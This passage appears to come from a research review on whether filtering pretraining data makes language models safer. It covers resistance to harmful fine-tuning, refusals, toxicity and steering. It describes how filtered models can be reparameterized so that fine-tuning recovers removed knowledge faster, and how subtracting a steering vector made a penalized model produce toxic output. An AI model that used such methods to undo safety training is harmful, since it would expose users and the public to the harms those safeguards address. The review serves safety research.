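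Two sets of parameters can produce the same outputs and still respond differently to training. In the two-parameter model, a = b = 0.01 and a = 1, b = 0.0001 give the same product and therefore the same behavior. Neither contains more information about the deleted data, but training takes about 570 steps from the first and about 150 from the second. Rosati and colleagues construct an extreme case in which a model's internal representation contains no information about the correct answers, yet the model learns them in a single gradient step.

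Their argument also works in reverse, since a model can keep all the information about an example while its output barely changes. Suppose a model is a single number that starts at 0, and one harmful example moves it to 0.1 or −0.1 depending on the example's label. Training on 20 harmless examples then shrinks the number by a tenth each time, leaving it at about 0.012 or −0.012. The output is close to zero, but its sign still identifies the harmful example's label.

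Rosati and colleagues then tested the models from *Deep Ignorance*. They changed the filtered model's parameters in a way that took little compute and left its outputs the same, then fine-tuned it for 293 steps. Its accuracy on the training questions reached 69.3%, compared with 58.5% without the change and 68.9% for the unfiltered model. A similar change made the unfiltered model learn more slowly than the original filtered one. They conclude that filtering may add little or no resistance once one allows for such changes.

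The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than the theorem. On questions outside the training set, the changed filtered model scored 54.0%, compared with 60.0% for the unfiltered model, so a gap may remain. The main comparison also sped up only the filtered model and covered three short runs. Still, the comparison shows that resistance to one fine-tuning method can overstate how much work an attacker needs.

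### Can a model refuse what it has never seen?

Filtering may also make later safety training harder. *Filtering vs finetuning* (Wu, 2021) compares the problem to raising an anti-racist child, who needs to learn about racism and how to oppose it. A model that has never read racist essays may still write one when asked, by generalizing from other essays. Wu therefore preferred to leave such text in pretraining and teach the right behavior afterwards, and expected this approach to work better relative to filtering as models improved.

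Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested the idea with toxic language in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*. They trained one-billion-parameter models on the same amount of clean web text, with posts from the forum 4chan making up 0% to 25% of the data. Models trained on more of these posts recognized toxic text better, and linear probes could read toxicity more accurately from their activations. The table gives toxicity scores from 0 to 100 for the models' continuations of test prompts.

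| Treatment after pretraining | Clean data only | 10% toxic data |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering away from toxicity | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering away from toxicity | 19.8 | 2.6 |

The toxic data made the model worse without treatment but better with it. Strong steering also harmed the toxic-data model's general language ability more than the other model's, which may partly explain its low score. The comparison under weak steering is fairer because the two models had nearly equal language ability. Increasing the toxic data beyond 10% made steering less effective again.

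Li and colleagues think a model trained on little toxic text represents toxicity along directions it shares with unrelated concepts. If so, filtering toxic text from pretraining data could make a later feature penalty less precise, because penalizing those directions would also disturb the unrelated concepts.

Rathi and Radford found the opposite for medicine. They trained their filtered models to refuse health questions and answer ordinary ones. The model trained with token removal refused health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model and still answered ordinary ones. The model trained with masking refused slightly less often than the unfiltered model. The model trained on filtered documents refused ordinary questions almost as often as health questions.

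Probes showed that the filtered models could tell medical tokens from others almost as well as the unfiltered model, especially at larger sizes. But the filtered models struggled to distinguish neurology from infectious disease. Rathi and Radford suggest that the models had learned to separate familiar tokens from unfamiliar ones. That is enough to refuse a whole subject, but not to treat its parts differently. Toxicity is harder to recognize this way because toxic text mostly consists of words the model has seen in harmless contexts.

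O'Brien and colleagues propose a related distinction between knowledge and propensities. Scientific knowledge is precise and comes from a small part of the corpus, so deleting that part leaves a gap in what the model knows. A propensity, such as being toxic or complying with harmful requests, needs no special facts. They tested existing models trained on text filtered for harmful content and found that these were not consistently harder to fine-tune into bad behavior than unfiltered models. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) reports a similar limit. Filtering and rewriting the training data did not stop models from generalizing from safe data to unsafe behavior, but adding written reflections on safety to the pretraining text did.

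Flattery is also a tendency, and a model can flatter with ordinary words. The large amount of training needed to relearn filtered medical and biological knowledge is therefore weak evidence that filtering would make flattery equally hard to bring back.

### A penalty that left a suppressing direction

In *IF-GUIDE*, Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025) report that penalizing toxic training text can leave a model without any internal direction for toxicity. They used influence functions to find the 2% of training tokens that contributed most to toxic output, then trained new models with a weight of −1 on those tokens and 1 on all others.

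In a one-billion-parameter model, penalizing internal features reduced the share of prompts that produced at least one toxic answer in 25 attempts from 59% to 6.5%. Filtering out toxic documents and replacing them with clean text reduced it only to 36%. However, the filter and the penalty used different detectors, and the penalty made the model worse at predicting ordinary text.

Coalson and colleagues converted the activations at each layer into word predictions to see whether toxicity survived inside the model. On prompts where the ordinary model chose a toxic word, the penalized model gave such words an average probability of at most 0.4% at every layer. After DPO, the ordinary model still favored toxic words in its middle layers and reduced their probability only near its final layer.

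A steering test by Coalson and colleagues complicates the claim that the toxic direction is missing. They computed a steering vector from the penalized model's activations on toxic and non-toxic prompts. Adding this vector to the model's activations had no effect, but subtracting it led to toxic output on every prompt. They conclude that the model works at least partly by using a learned direction to suppress toxicity. Reversing that direction could not have produced toxic language in a model that had never learned it.
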